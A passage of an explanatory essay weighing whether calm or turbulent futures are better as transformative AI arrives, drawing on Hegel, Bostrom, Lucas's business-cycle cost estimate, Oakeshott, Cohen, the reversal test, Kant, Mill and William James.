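# Are orderly, uneventful futures better than eventful ones when technology transforms the world?

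## What counts as an orderly or an eventful future?

In an orderly future, change happens slowly and predictably enough for people to plan for it and correct it, without mass violence or sudden ruin. An eventful future is one of rapid, surprising or violent change. The choice between them becomes urgent when a technology seems likely to remake society as thoroughly as farming or industry did, as many people now expect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them hope that AI will arrive quietly and leave the world settled. Others think that a world without struggle would lack something important, or that a quiet arrival isn't possible.

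The well-known saying "May you live in interesting times" expresses a preference for quiet. English speakers usually call it a Chinese curse, but nobody has found a Chinese original. Garson O'Toole (2015), in *Quote: May you live in interesting times (Chinese curse?)*, traces the earliest known use to a speech that the British politician Austen Chamberlain gave to the Birmingham Unionist Association in March 1936, after Germany had violated the Treaty of Locarno. Chamberlain said he had heard the curse from a diplomat who had served in China. It may instead have come from his own family, because in 1898 his father Joseph told an audience that they were living in "most interesting times", and meant it at least half as praise. A genuine Chinese saying, from Feng Menglong's story collection of 1627, is blunter: it is better to be a dog in peaceful times than a human being in times of chaos.

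In the *Philosophy of History*, his Berlin lectures of the 1820s, Hegel said that world history "is not the theatre of happiness" and that "periods of happiness are blank pages in it". On his account, a person is happy when his condition suits his character, will and fancy. History moves through the tension between what individuals want for themselves and a larger purpose that they serve without knowing it, so nothing drives it forward while the two are in harmony. People often quote the line as though Hegel simply found happiness dull. Shortly before this remark, he says that a state is in its time of bloom, vigour and prosperity when its citizens' private interests match the common interest, though he adds that a state gets there only through long struggles. The blank pages are therefore a gap in the record, and we can learn little from them about how good the lives were.

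### Four things that "eventful" runs together

"Eventful" can mean fast-changing, unpredictable, hard to live through or interesting. A future can have some of these qualities without the others. They are easy to treat as one thing because a war usually has all four.

Computer chips improved quickly without surprise or bloodshed. The number of transistors on a chip rose roughly a million-fold in forty years, and for most of that time manufacturers planned their products around the next doubling. The effects of printing took generations to unfold, but as the economist Tyler Cowen points out in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), no one at the start had any real idea what they would be. Life can also be hard without being eventful. Parents in pre-industrial villages expected to bury some of their children, decade after decade, and few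 chroniclers recorded it. The Moon landing of 1969 was about as interesting as an event can be, although President Kennedy had announced the deadline eight years before and few people died in the programme.

The village is a problem for the view that an orderly life is a good one. Its misery was slow and foreseeable and involved neither mass violence nor sudden ruin. If the villagers had also had some power to correct it, the village would have met every part of the definition of order and could still have been a wretched place to live.

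The speed of change also has to be judged relative to the people who must keep up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with a thought experiment. If every historical process sped up by the same factor, the same events would take less time. But technology can accelerate while human thought and parliamentary calendars do not. People would then be in the position of someone who lived through the inventions of 1925 to 2025 but was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

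An upheaval is a change that overturns the lives, work or government of many people within a few years. Upheavals are often violent, but they can also be peaceful, as when a trade disappears.

### The passage and the destination

Much of the disagreement about quiet futures comes from people talking about different periods. The transition period covers the years when a transformative technology is spreading and institutions have not yet adjusted. The settled state is the lasting condition of the world afterwards. Each can be calm or eventful regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

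| | Quiet settled state | Lively settled state |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm transition** | Norway after it found oil in 1969: the state saved much of the income, and the country stayed stable and rich | Sweden after 1814: industry and democracy came without war or revolution, and politics and invention stayed busy |
| **Turbulent transition** | Japan after the civil wars of the sixteenth century: some 250 years of peace under the Tokugawa shoguns | Europe after the printing press: wars of religion, and later modern science and industry |

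These analogies are loose, since they concern countries or one continent and only the printing press comes near the scale of a worldwide transformation. The table also simplifies them. Sweden stayed calm partly because more than one million Swedes emigrated, and Japan's stability ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

Still, the grid helps to place an argument such as Cowen's, which is about the passage. Most Americans now alive, he writes, have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", safe under American power and untouched by radical technological change. He expects that to end whatever anyone decides, so he sees no calm option to choose, and he would accept the printing press again even with the wars of religion. Cowen insists that nobody can predict the results of radical technologies, yet he is confident that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.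 Even if he is right that stasis is over, it remains open how rough the passage has to be. Someone who wants a careful, gradual transition to a restless and inventive world disagrees with him only about the passage.

### How large, how fast and how final

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as farming or industry did. The comparison comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, writes that most readers underestimate how large a change it implies. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still somewhat vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*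 (2019) argues that even with examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would consist of.

An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI capability that occurs once AI does most of the work of improving AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1966. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, identify such an explosion by advances that arrive in months or less when they would otherwise take years. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems, and the cycle repeats.

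Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles once. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace of progress holds steady, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

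That condition is very uncertain. The estimates rest on limited data, and the loop could slow if computing power for experiments runs short, some tasks resist automation, or training runs take a long time. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

To illustrate such a transition period, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. People first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War, from its outbreak to the atom bomb, lasts about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. The paper claims that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with progress at this rate, but explicitly does not claim that such progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

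The other two terms concern where humanity ends up. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could be worth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) divides such risks into four classes. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. For example, progress might level off somewhat above today's level, perhaps because a stable global regime blocks new technology. Bostrom would count this plateau as an existential catastrophe even if life on it were peaceful and comfortable for everyone.

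Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become practically impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden's *what is lock in*, on the forum LessWrong, defines a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Either a tyranny or the end of slavery could be locked in. An ordinary settled state is not locked in, because its inhabitants can still change it.

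### Who judges, and who counts

We can judge a future by how good it is to live in, which is the resident's view, or by how interesting it is to contemplate from outside, which is the spectator's view. O'Toole makes this contrast in explaining the "Chinese" curse. He notes that treachery, war and chaos make compelling reading, but many of the people in the story felt fear, hunger and pain. Hegel thought poorly of the spectator's position. He says that people worn out by the misery in the historical record retreat to "the quiet shore" and enjoy the distant shipwrecks in safety.

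Hegel went on to defend upheaval by its results rather than take the resident's side. He called history a "slaughter-bench", asked what final aim could justify such sacrifices, and answered that it was the growing consciousness of human freedom. His defence succeeds only if the results came and gentler means would not have produced them. One can also defend eventful times entirely from the resident's view, by arguing that struggle makes life better for the people who struggle, and neither argument depends on anyone enjoying the spectacle.

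Views also differ on whose lives count. The person-affecting view counts only how an outcome affects people who already exist. It draws on the intuition that a bad act must be bad *for* someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* takes from Derek Parfit. The impersonal view also counts the lives that would come into existence. The encyclopedia's standard example is total utilitarianism, on which people should bring about as much well-being as they can, regardless of who has it.

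Parfit's best-known illustration, which Bostrom quotes, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. On the person-affecting view, the first war accounts for nearly all of the loss, since the second kills only another 1% of humanity. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom calculates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century.

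The same writer can judge futures by the interests of people now alive or impersonally, counting future generations too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the standpoint of people now alive to ask how soon AI far beyond human ability should arrive. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds this very uncharacteristic of him. In the version posted online, Bostrom explains that he set the impersonal analysis aside for later work, which he may never do. His conclusions about speed therefore aren't directly comparable with those of someone who counts future generations.

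### Four yardsticks for how people fared

Long-run charts are a poor guide to how a period looked to the people living through it. The two world wars barely show on Bostrom's graph of world population, and they look small compared with industrialisation on Muehlhauser's six measures. Historians mostly use real wages, adult height, mortality and reported life satisfaction to find out how people fared in a particular upheaval.

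A real wage is a money wage divided by the price of the things that workers buy. If pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 12 while the same basket of bread, rent and fuel goes from 10 shillings to 15, the real wage has fallen by a fifth. The size of the change depends on what the historian puts in the basket. Real wages also leave out the length and danger of the work, the foul air of a new town, unpaid labour at home and everybody without a wage, including people whose trade has just disappeared. If a weaver works three more hours a day to keep up his weekly earnings, he has lost those hours, but a series of weekly wages shows no change.

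Adult height reflects how much nutrition people had left for growth as children after illness and hard labour. It is useful because armies and prisons measured men long before anyone surveyed household budgets. But adults do not shrink when conditions collapse, so height shows almost nothing about how an upheaval affected people who were already grown. Recruits and prisoners are also an unrepresentative sample. When civilian jobs pay well, fewer strong, well-fed young men enlist, so the average height of recruits falls even though the population has not become shorter.

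Death rates are harder to dispute, where the registers are good. But the usual summary, life expectancy at birth, can mislead. If half of all children die in infancy and the rest live to 70, life expectancy is about 35, though nobody dies at that age. Mortality also leaves out suffering that doesn't kill, and a new vaccine or sewer can lower it while daily life gets worse in other ways. One measure can therefore improve while others worsen. A family that moves from a village to a factory town may earn more, but more of its children may die and its sons may grow up shorter.

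Reported life satisfaction comes closest to capturing how residents judge their own lives. Surveyors ask people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. Such surveys became common only in the second half of the twentieth century, too late to measure life satisfaction during the Industrial Revolution or either world war. They also exclude people who have died, so the average can hold steady through a disaster that killed the worst-off. Survivors may also get used to hardship or change what they mean by a 6, and researchers can't tell from a steady score which of these has happened.

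## Why might an uneventful future be better for the people in it?

Wages, height, mortality and life satisfaction measure how a period went for the people living in it. Readers of history tend to judge it as spectators instead. If they judge the future the same way, they will underrate quiet futures. This is the simplest argument for quiet, but it only removes a bad reason for wanting excitement. The positive arguments are that unsteady fortunes make people worse off, that upheaval wrecks their plans, and that some things deserve keeping because they already exist.

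### A good story and a good place to live

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which people have safely developed AI far beyond human ability and use it well. Nobody has to work for any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature. This sounds dreary to many people. Bostrom replies that we tend to ask how interesting such a future is to look at, when we should ask how good it would be to live in. A town where the harvest is good and everyone's operation goes well would give a novelist almost nothing to write about, but the people who live there don't need their lives to make a good story.

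On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom agreed with his host that vivid dystopias outnumber vivid utopias. He said most people could name *Brave New World* or *1984*, but the average person would struggle to name a single utopia. Writers need conflict, so we should expect this however pleasant a utopia would be to live in. But Bostrom added that, by and large, you wouldn't want to live in the utopias people have attempted, because they seem too pat or cloying, like a plastic toy. Some quiet worlds seem dull to readers because they would also be dull to live in, so we can't tell from a reader's dislike alone whether she is judging the story or the life it describes.

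The word "interesting" is also ambiguous. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that the book under review spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting, and he came away convinced that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he valued. A life can absorb the person living it, or it can deserve a stranger's attention, and many gardeners and chess players are absorbed in lives that don't call for a stranger's attention. Once we stop judging a future as spectators, the stranger's interest no longer counts, but boredom is still bad for the people who live there.

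The spectator's error can also make people overrate calm. City readers of pastoral poetry enjoyed the peace of shepherds who were cold and poor, and an outsider can make the same mistake about any life whose misery is too slow to notice. People can also underrate great change. An essay on the blog Hands and Cities warns that they tend to picture utopia as their current lives with the problems removed and a setting they like, and so may drastically underestimate how good, and how different, the future could be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom even asks readers not to dismiss by reflex a life of perfect, artificially produced bliss, which would be almost entirely uneventful. The spectator's error is therefore a good reason to distrust first reactions to any imagined future, but it can't show that a quiet one is better.

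### What unsteady incomes cost

One economic reason to prefer calm is that an extra £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. A person therefore loses more welfare when her income falls in a bad year than she gains when it rises by the same amount in a good one. Economists commonly assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare.

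Take a worker who earns 50 one year and 150 the next, and so on in alternation. Her average income is 100. Her average welfare is

(ln 50 + ln 150) / 2 = (3.912 + 5.011) / 2 = 4.461 = ln 86.6

She is therefore exactly as well off as someone with a steady 86.6. The swings alone cost her 13.4% of her average income.

She could avoid the loss by saving 50 in each good year and spending it in the next bad one. That works if she can see the bad year coming and the bank still exists by then. But many upheavals take away income and savings at the same time.

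The economist Robert Lucas asked, in *Models of Business Cycles* (1987) and again in *Macroeconomic Priorities* (2003), what share of spending the average American would give up to eliminate all fluctuation around the long-run trend. For small fluctuations the answer is roughly ½γσ², where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption around its trend and γ measures dislike of risk. In American data since the Second World War, σ was about 0.032. Under logarithmic utility γ is 1, which gives a cost of about 0.0005, or a twentieth of 1% of spending. By this estimate, someone who spends $40,000 a year would give up about $20 a year to abolish the business cycle.

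This is strong evidence that steadiness isn't worth a great deal in normal times. The result doesn't carry over to upheavals, because the loss grows with the square of σ. The worker whose income alternates between 50 and 150 has a σ of about 0.55, some 17 times Lucas's, so her loss is more than 250 times as large.

Critics have also replied that Lucas's average consumer doesn't exist, since a recession leaves most people's incomes unchanged and cuts a few people's drastically. Suppose that total income falls 1% in bad years and rises 1% in good ones. If everyone shares equally in both, the swings cost each person 0.005% of income. If the bad-year loss instead falls on 2% of workers, each of whom loses half her income, the cost to someone who doesn't know whether she will be among them is about 0.2%, nearly 40 times as much. That is still small, but only because it averages over everyone who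 might have been unlucky. The workers who are unlucky lose half a year's income, and losing a job can also harm their health.

Steadiness may also mean slower growth. Lucas thought that policies to raise long-run growth offered far larger gains than further smoothing did. Suppose our worker's unsteady economy grows one percentage point a year faster than a steady one in which she would have earned 100. She needs about 14 years of the extra growth before a typical year is as good as it would have been in the steady economy, and about 29 years to make up the earlier losses. That may be worthwhile if she is 25, but it is a bad trade at 65 unless she cares about what happens after her death.

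All of this assumes that logarithms describe how people feel about gains and losses. In *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (2018), Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and co-authors instead looked at reported life satisfaction in three large surveys, one covering more than 150 countries. They found that satisfaction was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth. Logarithmic utility can't produce that gap, because it gives gains and losses of 2% or 3% almost equal weight. So Lucas's calculation probably leaves out part of what a recession does to people.

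Comparing growth with satisfaction can't isolate what causes the harm, since a shrinking economy also brings layoffs and fear. The finding is also limited to economies that shrink. De Neve and his co-authors give no reason to expect people to be miserable in an economy whose growth jumps between 1% and 5%, which is volatile but never shrinks. Their evidence supports a future without slumps, but that future could still be eventful.

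### Plans made for a world that then changes

In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Jeremy Bentham based his case for secure property on the argument that expectation lets people form a general plan of conduct and joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. A carpenter, for example, spends years learning joinery because she expects to earn a living from it for decades, and a couple buy a house near family because they expect the town to keep having jobs.

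Training for a trade is worthwhile only if the trade is likely to last long enough to repay it. Suppose the training costs £30,000 in fees and lost wages, then adds £3,000 a year to earnings over a 40-year career. If the trade has a 2% chance of disappearing each year, the training brings in about £83,000 on average. If the chance is 20%, it brings in about £15,000, half of what it cost, so it isn't worth doing. People who trained before the danger appeared lose what they put in. Younger people stop learning the trade, and society goes without their skills even if the trade survives.

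The damage here comes more from surprise than from the size of the change. When a trade is going to disappear, twenty years' notice lets most older workers finish their careers in it while the young learn something else.

Money can, at least in principle, make up for a wasted apprenticeship, but it is less clear what could make up for losing one's bearings. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott wrote that "change is a threat to identity, and every change is an emblem of extinction", in a passage that appears in The Tory Imagination's *The Great Eternal Now* (2013). He thought the identity of a person or a people was an unbroken series of accidents that matter because they are familiar, and that the only way to defend it was to rely on whatever hasn't yet changed while absorbing what has. For example, when the Maasai had to leave their old country for a reserve in Kenya, they gave the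 names of their old hills, plains and rivers to the new ones. The story is evidence that people can keep their identity through a drastic change, although the Maasai still lost their old pastures.

Expectations deserve less respect when they depend on somebody else's misery. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted £20 million to the slave owners, whose plans the law had upset, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Bushnell (2022), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, raises a more general difficulty for defences of the status quo like Oakeshott's, which is that individuals and their practices may conflict, so people are apt to value the same institutions differently. A settled world suits those whose plans already fit it. Age matters too, and Oakeshott grants that the young are often adventurous and like nothing better than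 to take a chance. A twenty-year-old with no house, trade or children has put little into the present arrangements, so it isn't foolish of her to take a chance on different ones.

### Keeping what already has value

Oakeshott made his fullest case for the familiar in "On Being Conservative". He gave it as a lecture at Swansea in 1956 and published it in 1962, according to Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (2024). He describes conservatism as a disposition rather than a doctrine. The conservative enjoys what he has because it is familiar, without thinking it better than every alternative, and his attitude to it is "Stay with me because I am attached to you". The conservative also believes that "a known good is not lightly to be surrendered for an unknown better" (quoted in Pulled Quotes' *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*).

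Attachment and caution are separate reasons for wanting things to stay as they are. Caution loses its force once people know that the new thing is better, as they might after a long trial. Attachment, the more unusual reason, keeps its force even then.

Oakeshott limits the claim. In a passage collected in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, he says that the inclination will be weak or absent if the present is "arid", and strongest where there is much to enjoy and an evident risk of losing it. Villagers who expected to bury some of their children had little cause to feel it. He also thought it consistent to be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else, as Liberty Fund notes. Someone could share his disposition, want dull and steady government, and still welcome a rush of new science and music. A reader commenting on the Pulled Quotes extract objected that our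 forebears embraced risk and that we benefit enormously from it. That seems right, since people can't grow fond of a thing until somebody has made it.

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this attachment into a claim about value. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. He gives three reasons. A valuable thing can matter as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. It can also matter because of its special relation to someone. And people should accept some things as given, because not everything is theirs to shape.

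Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses Cohen's bias towards existing things in symbols. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets because it already exists. Replacement is then right only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). If an old library is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 15, Cohen would keep it over a new one worth 110 but not over one worth 120. He concedes that this preference is "an expensive taste", but he declined to say how large the extra weight should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an account of how far practice should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. Without some idea of the size of Δ, we can't use Cohen's view to decide whether a quiet future is preferable to a more eventful one of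 greater value.

Bader also finds that, over time, the bias can oddly favor keeping the results of a mistake. Suppose that the city can replace its library with a design worth 110 or one worth 120. It should choose the better design, but it builds the worse one by mistake. The new library now exists, so it gets its own extra weight, say 15 again, which brings it to 125. The city should then no longer replace it with the design worth 120. If the same reasoning holds for whole societies, an upheaval that nobody should have started would leave behind things that conservatives must then protect.

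He also asks how to weigh existing bad things, which Cohen does not address. If existing goods get extra weight, perhaps existing evils should too. A regime worth −10 would then count as −13, so a revolution that installs one worth −12 would look like an improvement. Once in place, the new regime would count as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 would also look like an improvement, and life would keep getting worse.

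For transformative technology, though, the most important part of Bader's reading is how he interprets "existing". On that reading, Cohen extends his bias to future things that will exist whatever anyone does. If the old world is bound to give way to a particular new one, both have the same kind of claim, and the bias gives no reason to regret the change. Anyone who agrees with Cowen that stasis is over therefore can't appeal to Cohen's bias as a reason to regret its end. Many people who favour a slow transition hope to change the date, but if only the date is open, Bader finds it unclear whether cherishing the old thing means delaying its end.

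Later writers have tried to find better support for this view. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, even things of no great value, and that breaking those attachments hurts. This gives a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to. A sceptic will answer that we should then try to have fewer attachments. Quigley replies that someone who always strives for improvement may be less happy than someone content with what she has, even if most of the striving succeeds. A husband who would leave his wife for a similar woman with slightly better qualities has gone wrong, but so has one who puts up with anything.

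Quigley's version also explains the wish to bring back what has recently been lost, because attachment outlives its object and fades gradually. The philosopher Jacob Nebel imagined that someone had wrecked All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, to replace it with something slightly more valuable, and that Cohen could press a button to restore it. A conservative would surely press it, but a bias towards whatever exists now favours the replacement.

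Many of Cohen's cases also have a simpler explanation. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) treats historical significance as a source of value. A medieval bridge may then be worth more than a more beautiful new one, so someone who wants the most valuable outcome has reason to keep it even without a bias toward existing things.

### The reversal test

A writer at the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) suspects that Cohen has mistaken a psychological quirk for a principle. We would all refuse to swap our loved ones for strangers we would get on with even better, but this may show only that attachment distorts our preferences, in a way that is fortunate for us.

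In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect such distortions. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they cite much evidence that people have it. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose their current service, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was getting. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

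The test itself goes as follows.

1. Someone believes that raising some quantity above its present level would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, from which a small step either way leads downhill. Few levels are like that.
4. She therefore owes a reason for thinking that the world happens to be at one. If she has none, we should suspect status quo bias.

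Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe method of raising human intelligence, but the test also applies to the pace of technological change. Someone who fears faster change should ask whether slower change would be an improvement. If she thinks it would, she passes the test without further argument. Bostrom and Ord say much the same of Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to believe parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. If she thinks slower change would also be worse, she has to explain why today's pace is better than either alternative.

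Bostrom and Ord examine four respectable reasons for keeping something at its current level. Evolution may already have set that level well, as it has matched the size of the heart to the size of the body, though nothing comparable has set the pace of invention. The burden of moving to a better level may outweigh the benefit, which could be why the United States is right not to adopt the metric system. The possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains. Finally, on a person-affecting view, benefits to people who would exist only because of the change may not count.

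Transition costs and risk are the serious objections to a transformative technology. Bostrom and Ord observe that transition costs are one-off, while the benefits of enhancement would be permanent. This is less comforting to someone who lives through the transition but dies before most of the benefits arrive. On risk, they insist that uncertainty alone proves nothing, because surprises can be good. An early hominid deciding whether to acquire human intelligence could hardly have foreseen music or medicine. That is a fair reply to vague dread, but not to a specific danger that outweighs the expected gain.

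To get around these replies, they add a double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison begins to clear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poison unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to stop this. If so, enhanced intelligence must be good on balance, even counting the transition costs and risks, and the therapy would have been worth using without any poison.

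A similar example applies to the pace of change. Suppose that a long energy shortage threatens to slow medical research, and governments keep the pace steady by training more scientists. When the shortage ends, research will speed up unless the governments dismiss the extra scientists. Anyone who would keep them has a reason to want somewhat faster research now.

The word "somewhat" matters because, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a note, the simple test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. A wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one, so the best pace of progress could easily lie between today's and ten times today's. The test can therefore challenge someone who thinks the present pace is ideal, but it gives almost no support to someone who wants a century of change in a decade.

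Much of Cohen's view survives the test, which applies to quantities, such as intelligence or speed, while Cohen cares about particular things, such as a college or a painting. He wants to keep these things even though he grants that the replacement would be better, so he isn't mistaking the familiar for the optimal. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) avoids the charge of bias altogether by arguing that the reason to conserve a thing lies in its qualities. But none of this justifies defending today's institutions or rate of change merely because we already have them.

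Attachment to the familiar also counts, but only as much as people will actually feel its loss. Bostrom and Ord accept that emotional reactions to a change are among its consequences and should be counted. They add that people may misjudge how strong those reactions will be, and they cite evidence that people overestimate how long such feelings last. They also describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. Because the gifts were random, about half the students should have wanted the other one, but around 90% kept their own. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may simply have grown attached to their gifts, in which case keeping them was not irrational. If so, attachment forms very quickly, and people born after a great change will be as fond of their world as we are of ours. The loss that Quigley describes would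 then fall mainly on those who knew the old world.

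## What would be missing from a world without upheaval?

Upheaval can take away people's income, their plans and things they love. Several philosophers have argued that people spared those losses would still lead less full lives. Hardly any of these philosophers wanted famine or civil war, but they feared that people who never meet resistance would leave their talents undeveloped, or would become bored and contemptible. We can test each argument by asking whether an orderly society could supply what the philosopher thinks would be missing. If hard work, rivalry or free choice would be enough, the argument gives no reason to want upheaval.

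### Shepherds and islanders

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), attributed human progress to "unsocial sociability". People need company, but each also wants his own way and expects the others to resist. This resistance overcomes their laziness. Vanity, greed and the desire for power drive them to win rank among neighbours they can neither tolerate nor leave, and in the process they develop their talents, taste and eventually moral principles. Kant thought "all talents would remain hidden" in the life of an Arcadian shepherd, with its harmony, contentment and mutual affection.

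Most of the discord that Kant praised is rivalry under law. He compared citizens to trees in a forest, which grow straight because they compete for air and light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. But he thought that war and constant preparation for it "stunt the full development of human nature", and he wanted states to join a league that would end war. He preferred such a peace even though he admitted that the vitality of mankind might fall asleep in it. He thought devastation and exhaustion would eventually push states into the league, which makes upheaval useful as a means, but he added that "reason could have told them at the beginning" to take that step.

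Kant also assumes that nature intends every creature's capacities to develop fully. Someone who thinks human abilities evolved by natural selection has no reason to believe this, and needs some other reason to count an unused talent as a loss when the shepherds don't miss it.

Kant faced this problem in November 1785, when he reviewed a book by his former pupil Johann Gottfried Herder. Sikka (2007) explains in *On the Value of Happiness* that much of their dispute concerned a section in which Herder called happiness an individual good, shaped everywhere by practice, tradition and custom. In his answer, quoted in Theories of Race's *Johann Gottfried von Herder*, Kant imagined that the happy people of Tahiti, never visited by more civilised nations, lived in peaceful indolence for thousands of centuries. He asked why they should exist at all, and whether happy sheep and cattle would have done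 just as well.

Herder could reply that a happy life needs no further purpose. If someone asks why a nation of accomplished professors should exist, Kant must eventually say that reason and freedom are valuable in themselves, and Herder can say the same of happiness. The comparison with sheep is harder for him to answer, because if contentment is all that matters, it is hard to explain why a contented person is worth more than a contented sheep. But one can answer that friendship, music and knowledge of the sea also make a life good, and the Tahitians had all of these without any help from European history.

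Kant's Tahiti was also largely imaginary. When the traveller Georg Forster was there with Captain Cook in 1774, they saw a fleet of more than a hundred war canoes preparing to attack a neighbouring island, though Forster, whom Sikka cites, called Tahiti "one of the happiest spots on the globe". Kant imagined the islanders without foreign visitors, but the visitors who did come brought diseases that, together with war, killed most of the islanders within a few generations. This upheaval is weak evidence that the islanders would benefit from an end to their supposed indolence.

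Kant also argued from how life feels to the person living it. In lectures that Sikka quotes, he said that satisfaction "uses itself up" and that "our best happiness lies here in work". This is plausible, but it is an argument for having something to do, and fishing or boatbuilding would be enough.

John Stuart Mill described in more detail what people might do without constant rivalry. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he considered a "stationary state" in which capital and population have stopped growing. Earlier economists dreaded it, and Adam Smith assumed that most people would live in hardship. Mill thought it would be a considerable improvement on the England of his day. He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of an economy in which everyone struggles to get ahead, and he preferred one where nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer and nobody fears that others will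 push them back.

To reach a state in which only wealth and population stood still, Mill wanted people to have fewer children and the law to limit how much anyone could inherit. People would have as much scope as ever for moral and social progress, and would give it more attention once they stopped worrying about getting ahead. Mill doubted that the machines invented so far had lightened anyone's daily toil, but in this state invention would continue and would finally shorten the working day.

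Mill partly agreed with Kant. He wrote that until people have learned better, it is preferable for the struggle for riches to keep them busy than for them to "rust and stagnate", and that "while minds are coarse they require coarse stimuli." The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether people can outgrow the need for rivalry, and Mill offers little evidence that they can.

Events since Mill wrote give him only modest support. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes expected people a century after him to be four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom's rough estimate is that people work perhaps 25% less. They took most of the gain as extra consumption, partly to outdo one another. Two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht can't both have it, however much the economy grows. Mill's stationary state therefore depends on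 people changing what they want, which growth alone hasn't achieved. But if Mill was wrong about this, people would still compete over yachts, which they can do without any upheaval.

### William James at the lake

The American philosopher William James described his distaste for a quiet world in "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture printed in James (1899), *Talks to Teachers on Psychology*. He had gone to Chautauqua, a lakeside educational resort in New York State, for a day and stayed for a week. The resort had thousands of residents, a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices and endless ice-cream soda, but no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. He was astonished to feel relieved when he left. He could not stand "this atrocious harmlessness of all things", and he wanted something savage to set the balance straight, even if it were as bad as an Armenian massacre. Ottoman troops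 and mobs had recently killed tens of thousands of Armenians.

James concluded at first that the resort lacked danger and strain. He thought our emotions require the *sight* of a struggle. Then he saw, from a train near Buffalo, a workman high on the edge of an iron building, and realised that he had been looking at life with "the eyes of a remote spectator". He had wanted heroism while ignoring the people who showed it every day on bridges, freight trains and fishing boats.

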